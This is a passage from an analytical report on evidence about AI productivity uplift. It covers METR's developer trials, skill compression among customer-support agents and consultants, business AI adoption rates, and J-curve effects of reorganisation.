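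METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because people choose which tasks to bring to Claude Code. The AI model probably also overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI. When several staff members estimated their own speedups for a few days, every estimate was lower than the figure from the transcripts.

The person with the highest figure kept more than two agents running at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. METR concluded that a trial in which developers do one task at a time may miss some of the benefit of agents. It suggested letting participants work on several tasks at once, or giving them larger tasks to divide among agents.

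### Trials that fewer people would refuse

To reduce refusals, METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer heavy AI users would agree to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

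Researchers can also recruit people who do not yet depend on AI. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial among social scientists who had not adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those offered access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

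Nobody in this trial had to give up a tool they relied on. But people who have not yet adopted coding agents may gain less from them than enthusiasts do, and the number of non-adopters is shrinking every month. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers, or researchers may abandon them.

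A third approach is to give everyone AI and randomize which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run faster. Some used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and others its newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

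Because METR set the task, participants could not withhold work that suited AI, and nobody had to work without AI. Researchers can repeat such a comparison whenever a new model comes out, and extending it may be fairly cheap. METR (2026) puts the cost of one trial of AI assistance in biology at $1.9 million, but notes that most costs were fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants have joined.

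The pilot does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI. To calculate that, one would need a separate estimate for the older model:

uplift of new model over no AI = uplift of old model over no AI × uplift of new model over old model

If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 had no effect, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. Researchers could compare later models in the same way, but the effect of Opus 4.6 would still be unknown, and errors would add up with each comparison. To measure that effect, they would still have to persuade enough people to do the task without AI at least once.

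A ratio of hours can also make a small difference in results look large. Suppose the Opus 4.6 users made hardly any improvements after the first five hours. People using a slightly better model could then match their final result in about half the time, even though both groups would end the day with scripts that ran at nearly the same speed. The 1.8x therefore matters less if progress had slowed a lot by the eighth hour.

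Making a script run faster is also unusually well suited to AI because anyone can check the result by timing it. Gains may be smaller on work where people disagree about what counts as a good result. The study of Anthropic's export-control cut-off found no sign that losing Fable 5 reduced the share of developers' pull requests that reviewers accepted. Both findings can be right, since a model may save hours on a fixed task without changing how often reviewers accept ordinary work.

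The pilot is closer to AI research than METR's open-source trials were, but one optimisation task is only a small part of what researchers do. Evaluators need internal evidence to judge the effect on a whole company, and METR sought such evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### What refusal to work without AI means

One could argue that the refusals are evidence of a large gain, because people who know a tool well would not turn down money to keep using it if it barely helped them. In a July 2026 note for METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa cites the refusals as one reason to doubt that AI speeds up only a small part of developers' work.

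The pay strengthens this argument. Suppose a developer plans to do some open-source tasks anyway, and they would take ten hours with AI. At an uplift of 1.2x, doing half of the tasks without AI adds one hour, and METR would pay $550 for the 11 hours. At 2x, it adds five hours, and METR would pay $750, or $150 for each extra hour. A developer who cared only about time and money would almost certainly accept the first offer, and many would accept the second. Those who refused presumably expected a large uplift, valued their time very highly, or disliked working without AI for other reasons.

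But expectations of a large uplift can be wrong, as the first trial showed. Most of its participants kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average. Kwa also accepts that people may spend more time on AI-assisted coding because it is fun. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber, which suggests that comfort and habit matter as well as speed.

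The measured gain from AI could grow without any improvement in AI if developers who are used to working with it forget details they once knew or lose patience with debugging by hand. To detect this, researchers would need to compare how fast the same developers work without AI now and how fast they worked without it earlier, on similar tasks.

Answers about money have similar weaknesses. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get much of the benefit of faster work, so employees may not know what it is worth. For a future survey, METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, which would make people think harder about the price they name.

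The increase in refusals to work without AI since early 2025 is more informative than the refusals alone, because developers already enjoyed using AI and overestimated its benefits then. METR thinks the main cause is that developers now expect more from AI, though it accepts that the lower pay probably contributed. Higher expectations are some evidence that the real uplift has grown, since developers have some idea of where AI helps, but they are poor evidence of its size. They also do little to decide between the fast-transformation and slow-diffusion views. Both views are consistent with individual programmers changing their habits within a year, and under the slow-diffusion view the longer delays come when whole organisations have to change.

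## Gains for novices and for experts

The developers in METR's first trial were experts in their own projects, and AI slowed them down. In several other occupations, AI has helped new and weak workers a lot and the best workers hardly at all. The result is *skill compression*, a narrowing of the gap between weak and strong performers when both use AI.

Which workers gain from an AI tool suggests how capable it is. A tool that passes on what experts already know can help beginners catch up, but it helps experts little. But if the tool is better than the experts, it should help them too, or make them unnecessary. The fast-transformation view requires AI to surpass experts, at least in AI research.

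### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American firms by chat. The AI tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and links to technical documents, and agents could ignore its suggestions.

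The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because its budget was limited and only two people ran the training. Agents on the same team therefore got access at different times, so the researchers could compare how output changed for agents who got the tool and for those who did not have it. They estimate that the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 0.30, or 15%.

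Managers chose which agents got the tool first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The agents who got the tool were already more productive than those who never did, and the estimated gain would have been 24% without adjusting for differences between agents. An earlier pilot randomly assigned the tool to about half of a group of roughly 50 agents and gave similar results. However, the records of its control group were missing, so the researchers had to compare the pilot's AI users with all the other agents.

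The gains varied widely by skill and experience. Less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30% more problems per hour with the tool, and the weakest fifth solved 36% more. The top fifth showed no significant change in output, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and their customers were slightly less satisfied. After two months on the job, agents with the tool performed as well as agents without it did after more than six.

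Some convergence would have happened anyway, because people who score badly in one month were often just unlucky and tend to do better in the next. The researchers checked for this and found that output rose after the rollout among weak, average and strong agents, so luck probably does not explain the result.

The tool seems to have worked by spreading the habits of the best agents. Its developers had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers. After the rollout, the weaker agents' messages became more like those of the stronger agents. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely also stayed faster when the tool was down, so they had apparently learned from it. The top agents had less to learn because many of the suggestions came from their own earlier work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the tool distracted them, or led them to accept an adequate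 reply when they could have written a better one.

The trial at Alibaba, which used random assignment, found a similar pattern. *Generative AI in Action* divides the agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the month before the trial. Access to AI raised the weakest fifth's ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered the top fifth's by 0.28 points. The top fifth's customers also came back slightly more often with the same problem. When agents in the top fifth used AI, they spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly, which may be why their ratings fell. All the agents, including the top fifth, had been in the job for less than a year.

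The estimated gain for Alibaba's weakest agents may be inflated by improvement that would have happened without AI. Ratings for those with AI rose from 2.18 to 2.98, an increase almost exactly equal to the estimated effect. This implies that equally weak agents without AI hardly improved, which would be unusual for people selected for low ratings in a single month.

### Writing and consulting

Two experiments from 2023 made skill compression widely known. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. As aleximas reports, the ChatGPT users worked faster, and graders who did not know who had used it rated their texts 0.4 standard deviations higher. That gain would move an average writer past about 65% of the others. The weaker writers gained most, which narrowed the gap between them and the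 stronger ones.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced much better work. The weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, apparently because they trusted a confident wrong answer.

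Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary between these kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a later experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, also found that gains depended heavily on the task. It measured workers' earnings per minute, which rose with both speed and quality because good work earned a bonus. AI added $1.58 a minute on ordinary tasks but only $0.34 on "agentic" ones, which involve several steps and other software. The smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

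These experiments compared people whom employers had already selected for similar jobs. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. In late 2025, each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, along with several sources of information, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

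Without AI, participants who had completed more than half of a degree scored 0.55 standard deviations above the others. With AI, both groups did better and the gap shrank to 0.14. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI, and the gap among those who had used it earlier was 0.20. The assistant made up for most of the difference in education on the main task, but some difference remained when participants worked without it.

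### When the strong gain more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite pattern in a randomized trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. About half got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which they could ask about anything, and the rest got a standard business guide. Over the next two months, the assistant had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But it lowered them by about 8% for owners whose businesses had been performing below the median and raised them by about 15% for the others.

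The loss among the weaker businesses is better established than the gain among the stronger ones, because the confidence interval for the gain just includes zero. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and describes the gain more cautiously. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant in both versions.

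Weak and strong owners differed in what they did with the advice. Both groups were about equally likely to use the assistant, and they asked such similar questions that a program trained to tell the groups apart from their messages did no better than chance. They also got similar answers, averaging about 24 suggestions each. Weaker owners with the assistant were more likely than those without it to cut prices or advertise, which costs money if sales don't rise. Stronger owners more often chose something specific to their business, such as another source of power during blackouts. Otis and colleagues looked for this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

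Experts can gain more than novices when AI takes over the easy part of a job. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment in which a chatbot screened out uninterested customers before 40 sales agents took over. The skilled agents did as well or better with the harder conversations that remained, while the less skilled agents slowed down. At Alibaba, by contrast, the AI suggested what to say during the chat, which is the kind of help less skilled agents need.

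### Who uses AI, and for what

Imas argues in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, a post on the aleximas newsletter, that compression appears when an experiment fixes who uses AI and for what. Noy and Zhang, for example, chose the writing tasks and showed people how to use ChatGPT, while the Kenyan owners had to find their own uses for the assistant. Outside experiments, people also decide whether to use AI at all, and those who do are often already ahead. In Denmark, the workers who took up ChatGPT had earned more than others before it existed. In a Boston Consulting Group survey, managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff.

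If Imas is right, the trials show what AI could do for weaker workers if they used it as much and as well as everyone else, though stronger workers may still get most of the benefit in practice. Lichtinger similarly objects in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that trials in which everyone does the same task leave out several ways AI could affect inequality. For example, an employer may respond to AI by giving the best workers different work.

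Alibaba's trial supports only part of this explanation. Agents could choose whether to use each suggestion, and the weakest fifth did so in 39% of chats, compared with 18% for the top fifth. Letting workers choose whether to use AI therefore does not necessarily favour the stronger ones. But the agents did not have to find a use for the tool, because Alibaba had already decided what it was for and built it into the chat window.

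The later analysis of the Kenyan trial by Otis and colleagues contradicts Imas's claim that the weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder, more open-ended problems. It found no such difference in the questions and suggests that the ability to judge the answers mattered more than the choice of task.

The explanation is also so broad that almost any result in which strong workers gain more would fit it. Imas counts everything between getting access to AI and benefiting from it as part of adoption, including which tasks workers choose, how they use the AI and whether managers support them. A sharper test would be to give all workers the same AI, let some choose their tasks and give others a fixed list, and see whether compression appears only with the fixed list.

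### A toy model of compression

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows what compression can reveal about the AI itself. Suppose a person's output with AI is

output = s + w(A − s)

where s is the person's skill, A is the AI's level on the same scale, and w is the weight of the AI's contribution in the finished work. If w is 0, the person ignores the AI, and if it is 1, they hand in whatever the AI produces. The table uses a weight of 0.5, a novice with a skill of 40 and an expert with a skill of 90.

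| | No AI | AI level 80 | AI level 100 | AI level 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice's output | 40 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Expert's output | 90 | 85 | 95 | 115 |
| Gap | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The gap halves in every column with AI, whether the AI is worse than the expert or much better. In general,

gap with AI = (1 − w) × gap without AI

and A does not appear in this equation. Compression therefore shows how much people rely on AI, but not how good it is. The expert's own gain is more informative. It is w(A − s), which is negative if the AI is worse than the expert, close to zero if they are equally good, and positive if the AI is better.

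The top customer-support agents gained almost nothing, so in this model the tool's level was close to theirs, as one would expect from a tool trained on their chats. In the Argentine experiment, the gap between the more-educated and less-educated groups fell to about a quarter of its original size, so w is about 0.75. The less-educated group gained 1.24 standard deviations, which puts the AI about 1.65 standard deviations (1.24 ÷ 0.75) above that group's average without AI, and about 1.1 above the more-educated group's.

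The higher AI level in Argentina is not evidence of progress since GPT-3, because the tasks were different and people who have completed more than half of a degree are not experts at solving business problems by email. The calculation also cannot test the model, because it works out two unknowns from two results, and almost any two results would fit.

The model's predictions about future gains depend on whether AI surpasses experts. If AI only passes on experts' practice, its level will stay close to theirs, so novices' gains will stop growing and experts' gains will stay near zero however many new AI models come out. If AI surpasses experts, everyone's gains should grow, and the change should be easiest to see among experts. When the AI's level rises from 100 to 140, the novice's gain rises from 30 to 50, while the expert's rises fivefold, from 5 to 25.

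Larger gains for experts might not last, though. With an AI level of 140, the expert produces 115 with AI, less than the AI would produce alone, so an employer would have no reason to keep the expert on that task. This is true whenever the AI is better than the person, because the formula averages their levels and leaves out anything that only the person can do.

The gap between novices and experts also depends on how much each group uses AI. If the novice uses AI for a fifth of their work and the expert for four-fifths, an AI level of 100 gives outputs of 46 and 94, so the gap is 48, hardly smaller than without AI. When the AI level rises to 140, the outputs are 50 and 110, and the gap grows to 60. Differences in how much people use AI therefore matter more as AI improves.

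### When experts still have something to add

Most jobs include steps that AI does badly or is not allowed to do. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a job has two equally important steps and that

output = √(first step × second step)

Only a person can do the second step. The novice scores 40 on both steps, and the expert scores 90. Each hands the first step to AI once AI does it at least as well as they do.

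| AI's level on the first step | Novice's output | Expert's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| 90 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 160 | 80 | 120 | 40 |

At first only the novice benefits, so the gap shrinks. Once AI is better than the expert at the first step, both benefit, but the expert's output rises more because they are better at the remaining step. The ratio of the expert's output to the novice's falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and then stays there.

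In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) study a more general model of this kind and find that in many cases inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves. The result also depends on whether people who are good at one part of a job are good at the others. For example, if the best programmers at a firm are slow typists, a tool that types for them could widen their lead from the start.

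A trial of one model is therefore weak evidence about who will gain from the next one. The GPT-3 results in customer support could be accurate for a period when AI had caught up with the best agents but not passed them.

### Looking for the shift

To find out whether experts' gains are growing, researchers would need to give novices and experts the same task and randomly assign them an old model, a new model or no AI. They would also need to score the AI working alone on the same scale. If the new model helped experts much more than the old one did, that would be evidence that AI had become better than them at the task. If the AI alone did better than experts working with it, experts would no longer be needed for the task.

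None of the studies above has this design. METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, which compared an older and a newer model on one task, would come close to it with the addition of a group without AI and a comparison of novices and experts. An average gain is not enough to answer the question. For example, administrators who manage access to company systems worked 43% faster with an AI agent in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), but that average could come mostly from beginners' gains or mostly from veterans'.

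Studies of programmers give mixed results on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. In the Copilot field experiments of 2022 and 2023, which tested autocomplete, less experienced developers gained more. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers by Daniotti and others that found gains mainly among experienced ones. Newer models may not explain the difference, because Google's 2024 trial, which tested autocomplete and similar tools, also found larger effects for more experienced developers. A study of about 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, which Imas cites, found only a slight and statistically insignificant advantage for senior ones.

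Coding agents may suit experts better than autocomplete did, because someone has to divide the work into pieces and check the results. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that senior engineers were more likely than mid-level ones to try Copilot CLI, and junior engineers were less likely. One developer doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use such tools as effectively. Among engineers who tried the tool, however, seniority made little difference to whether they kept using it, and trying it doesn't show that they gained from it.

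Experienced developers report that agents speed them up. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on observations of 13 developers and a survey of 99. Many valued the speed but also cared about correct, readable code, and one complained that agents write messy, overlong code without enough instructions. This suggests that experts still improve what agents produce. But the reported speedups are the developers' own impressions, and METR's first trial showed that such impressions can be very wrong.

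### What compression says about the two views

Both views make it about equally likely that AI will at first narrow the gap between novices and experts. A tool trained on human work would probably reach the level of ordinary workers before that of the best, whether or not it then kept improving quickly. AI's effect on wages may not separate the views either. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate that AI narrows wage inequality whether its progress is slow or rapid, mainly because simpler tasks let less skilled workers compete for more jobs.

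Growing gains for experts would slightly favour the fast-transformation view, since they would show that AI does more than spread existing practice. Proponents of slow diffusion could also accept such gains, because their view allows for AI helping experts whose judgement is still the bottleneck. The fast-transformation view would have stronger support if AI working alone did whole jobs, including the parts that need judgement, better than experts using AI, because the human step in the second illustration would then have disappeared.

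Narrowing the gap between novices and experts matters less in AI research than in customer support, because the leading labs already employ some of the best researchers in the field. An AI that only brought weaker researchers up to that level would do little for each of these top researchers. It could still speed up a lab by running as thousands of cheap copies, as in *AI 2027*, provided there was enough compute for their experiments. Trials that compare one novice and one expert, each with an assistant, do not measure the effect of running many copies.

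## How far workers and firms have taken AI into their work

Even a large gain per worker does little for the economy if few people use AI or if they use it for little of their work. Adoption therefore has both *breadth*, how many use AI, and *intensity*, how much of their work they use it for. Published adoption rates for 2026 range from a quarter of American firms to almost nine in ten organisations worldwide, and nearly all of them measure only breadth.

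### Why adoption rates differ

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". The Bureau then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which would also cover a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write its adverts.

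Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, based on the Census Bureau's old survey question. Changing the question immediately raised the measured share to about 18%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. After an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term does not seem to have confused many businesses.

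Small changes in such series are easy to overinterpret. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo seemed to show large companies retreating from AI, because the rate of AI use among firms with 250 or more employees had fallen from about 14% to 12%. On the broader question, the rate for firms of that size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. This is the Bureau's main measure, which counts every firm equally. Weighted by employment, the rate was 32%, because large firms use AI more. The weighted rate is the share of workers employed at firms that use AI, not the share who use it themselves, since one user is enough for a firm to count.

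A larger share of workers say they use AI for their job than work at firms that report using it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that 45% of American workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their job in May 2026. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the rate in the same survey was about 41% in November 2025. One reason for the gap between workers and firms is that the worker survey includes people whom a survey of employers leaves out, such as the self-employed. Another is probably that some people use AI without their employer knowing or counting it.

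Worker surveys also disagree with each other. A Federal Reserve household survey in October 2025 found that only one in four workers used generative AI on the job (reported in The Washington Times, 2026). Bick and colleagues recruit from a paid online panel, whose members may be unusually comfortable with new software. However, their figures for ChatGPT use closely match those from a survey of randomly sampled home addresses, so the panel may not explain the gap.

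The highest rates come from executives and from records of spending:

- Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs and other financial executives. More than half said their firm had already invested in AI.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI.
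- In a McKinsey survey described by Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.
- Ramp, a company that handles business payments, found that 55.9% of the firms in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only Ramp's own sample of about 85,000.

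| Who is counted | What counts as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, one vote each | Any use in the last two weeks | 25% (October 2026) |
| US firms, weighted by employment | Any use in the last two weeks | 32% (winter 2025–26) |
| US workers aged 18 to 64 | Using generative AI for their job | 45% (May 2026) |
| Firms in Ramp's data | Paying for AI that month | 56% (September 2026) |
| Firms in four countries | An executive says the firm uses AI | 69% (published early 2026) |
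| Organisations in McKinsey's survey | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% (mid-2026) |

Each of these figures is correct for what it measures, but they measure different things. Most of the apparent surge in AI use between a 2024 Census figure and a 2026 McKinsey figure comes from the change in measure.

### Breadth and intensity

The worker survey by Bick and colleagues also measures intensity. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but AI assisted only 6.3% of all work hours. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives these figures and puts the time saved at 2.2% of work hours. Dividing by the share of users gives a rough picture of a typical user's week:

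share of users' hours assisted by AI = 6.3 ÷ 39.2 ≈ 16%

share of users' hours saved = 2.2 ÷ 39.2 ≈ 5.6%

In a 40-hour week, that is about six and a half hours of work with AI and a little over two hours saved, assuming that users work about as many hours as other people. The savings are workers' own estimates, since the survey asks users how many more hours they would have needed for the same work (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

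Most of the recent growth in AI-assisted hours comes from an increase in the number of users. From late 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week grew by a factor of about 1.39, and the share of hours assisted by AI grew by a factor of about 1.54. Hours per user therefore grew by a factor of only about 1.1 (1.54 ÷ 1.39), and this estimate is uncertain because the two series start at slightly different dates. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users rely more heavily on AI than before, whereas Bick and colleagues find that weekly hours per work user have stayed flat. Both could be right if existing users are using AI more while new users, who use it lightly, lower the average.

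Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. More than 80% of occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only about 15% have rates above 70%. Among individual tasks, fewer than 3% have rates above 50%, and the highest is 61%, for reading documents for technical information. So even on the tasks that suit AI best, many workers don't use it while others doing almost the same work do.

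Capability explains only part of this pattern. Researchers have scored occupations by how much AI could help with their tasks, and these scores account for 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption, depending on which score is used. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or weaker computer skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy use it more. Experienced users also apply AI to more of their tasks, which suggests that people may use it more intensively as they learn, even if the models don't improve.

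These measures can miss some uses of AI, a problem that will matter more as AI improves. Workers may not notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. When an agent does a whole job without a person, there are also no human work hours to count as "assisted". If firms move from assistants to such agents, the share of hours assisted could level off or fall while AI does more of the work.

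### The dispute over speed

Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* measures adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. By that measure, workers took up generative AI faster than the personal computer, and overall use, at work and at home, outpaced both the PC and the internet by a wider margin. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that nearly 40% of people were using generative AI in under two years, compared with 20% for PCs after three years. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* likewise concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, though it notes that newer technologies generally spread faster than older ones.

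Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, called an early version of the Bick paper a "hype case study". He objected that its 40% figure would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for a single limerick in the past month (Fortune, 2024). The Bick paper also estimated that generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan put these figures side by side under the heading "Adoption happens at human speed".

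The comparison with PCs also slightly favours AI, because in 1981 a firm had to buy an expensive machine and teach someone to use it, whereas a chatbot needs only a browser. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that generative AI spread quickly partly because computers and internet access were already in place. Quick sign-ups therefore show that AI is cheap to try, but they are weaker evidence that firms will reorganise around it faster than they did around the PC.

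Narayanan's objection has limits too. Intensity of use was low in 2024, but a low level is weak evidence about growth, and the hours assisted by AI have since risen by about half. Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have also become more accurate. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covered by TechInformed. Forecasts were close by 2025. About 9% of firms at the start of that year planned to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June was in line with this, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share using it had reached 25% by the start of November.

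Firms are no longer falling short of their plans for AI, at least for the modest step of using it somewhere in the business. If unforeseen obstacles were holding them back, one would expect them to keep falling short.

### An office assistant at 66 firms

The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment used logs of workers' office software to record directly what AI changes in a working week, which surveys cannot show. It ran between September 2023 and October 2024. At the time, Microsoft sold each firm at most 300 licences, and each firm gave at least 50 of them to randomly chosen volunteers.

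Most workers with a Copilot licence tried it, but fewer made it a habit. The share using it each week peaked at 55% and settled at about 37%. Use varied widely between firms. The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. Dillon and colleagues found that a worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, while the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained about 12%. Industry mattered much less than the firm did. The researchers could not see what the heavy-use firms did differently, though they suspect training or management.

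Evidence from other countries fits that suspicion. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links differences in AI use between the United States and Europe to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may differ in other ways.

Email changed most in the Copilot experiment. Dillon and colleagues estimate that regular use saved workers 3.6 hours a week on email, or 31% of the 11.7 hours they had spent on it before the trial. Regular users also bunched their email together, which freed about four more hours a week for long stretches of uninterrupted work. They may have finished documents 5% to 25% faster, though that evidence is weaker.

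Workers did not visibly use the freed time for different work. Regular users did not write significantly more documents or spend significantly more time in Word. Dillon and colleagues infer from this that workers had not changed the nature of their work or taken on new responsibilities. However, they could not read the emails or documents, so a worker who wrote the same number of reports but made them more ambitious would look unchanged. They also had no direct measure of output. Dillon and colleagues disclose that three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, although they had full control over the results they published.

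Workers with more close colleagues in the Copilot trial showed much the same pattern as the others, which suggests that access alone is not enough to change how teams work. But this is limited evidence about whole teams with Copilot, because the typical worker's team had licences for only 12% of its members and nobody had told these teams to reorganise. The experiment with 515 start-ups comes closer to testing redesigned work, because the treated firms learned how others had reorganised around AI. But start-ups have few old routines to undo, so even a large effect there would be weak evidence of how quickly a bank or a hospital could do the same.

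### Paying for reorganisation before output rises

Proponents of the slow-diffusion view usually cite the J-curve in response to anyone who expects quick gains from redesign. Suppose a firm with an output of 100 a year puts a tenth of its staff on redesigning its work for two years. Its output falls to 90 a year during the redesign and then rises to 115. The firm loses 20 in total and then gains 15 a year, so it makes up the loss about three years and four months after it started. A researcher who compared the firm with its rivals in the second year would conclude that AI had reduced its output by 10%.

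This argument has two versions. In one, the firm is producing a better way of working, and the loss appears only because accounts leave out the value of that. In the other, the disruption causes a real loss because machines stand idle, stock piles up and people make mistakes with the new system.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found evidence of disruption in US manufacturing. They worked with the Census Bureau to survey factories in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to records of tens of thousands of businesses. Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, capital and materials a factory uses. These factories also accumulated unfinished goods, bought more robots and shed workers.

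Some firms that adopt AI would have done well or badly without it. To account for this, McElheran and colleagues looked at factories whose use of AI depended on whether they had people with the right skills, and estimated that AI reduced productivity there by about 44%. They warn that this figure does not apply to digitally advanced firms that were ready for AI. It also depends on the assumption that having AI skills on site affects productivity only through AI use, which is hard to check.

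Older factories accounted for much of the loss. About half of their loss came from abandoning structured management practices that had worked well before, such as systematic production tracking. The later recovery was stronger at younger factories, where a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use went with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. These gains may overstate the average adopter's experience, because only surviving businesses can show a recovery. The data also do not include the year each factory adopted AI, so it is impossible to tell how long the dip lasted.

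This is good evidence that a J-curve can happen but weaker evidence that one is happening now. The factories used prediction systems from before ChatGPT, in production lines where a change to one step disturbs the others. A law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions risks much less and can cancel them. The median firm in the finance chiefs' survey expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. With spending that low, many firms may not have started the reorganisation yet, and so may have avoided the dip.

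### What executives report

In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Finance chiefs were more optimistic, reporting that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025 and that they expected a 3.0% gain in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the productivity gain implied by the finance chiefs' answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment. It was about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

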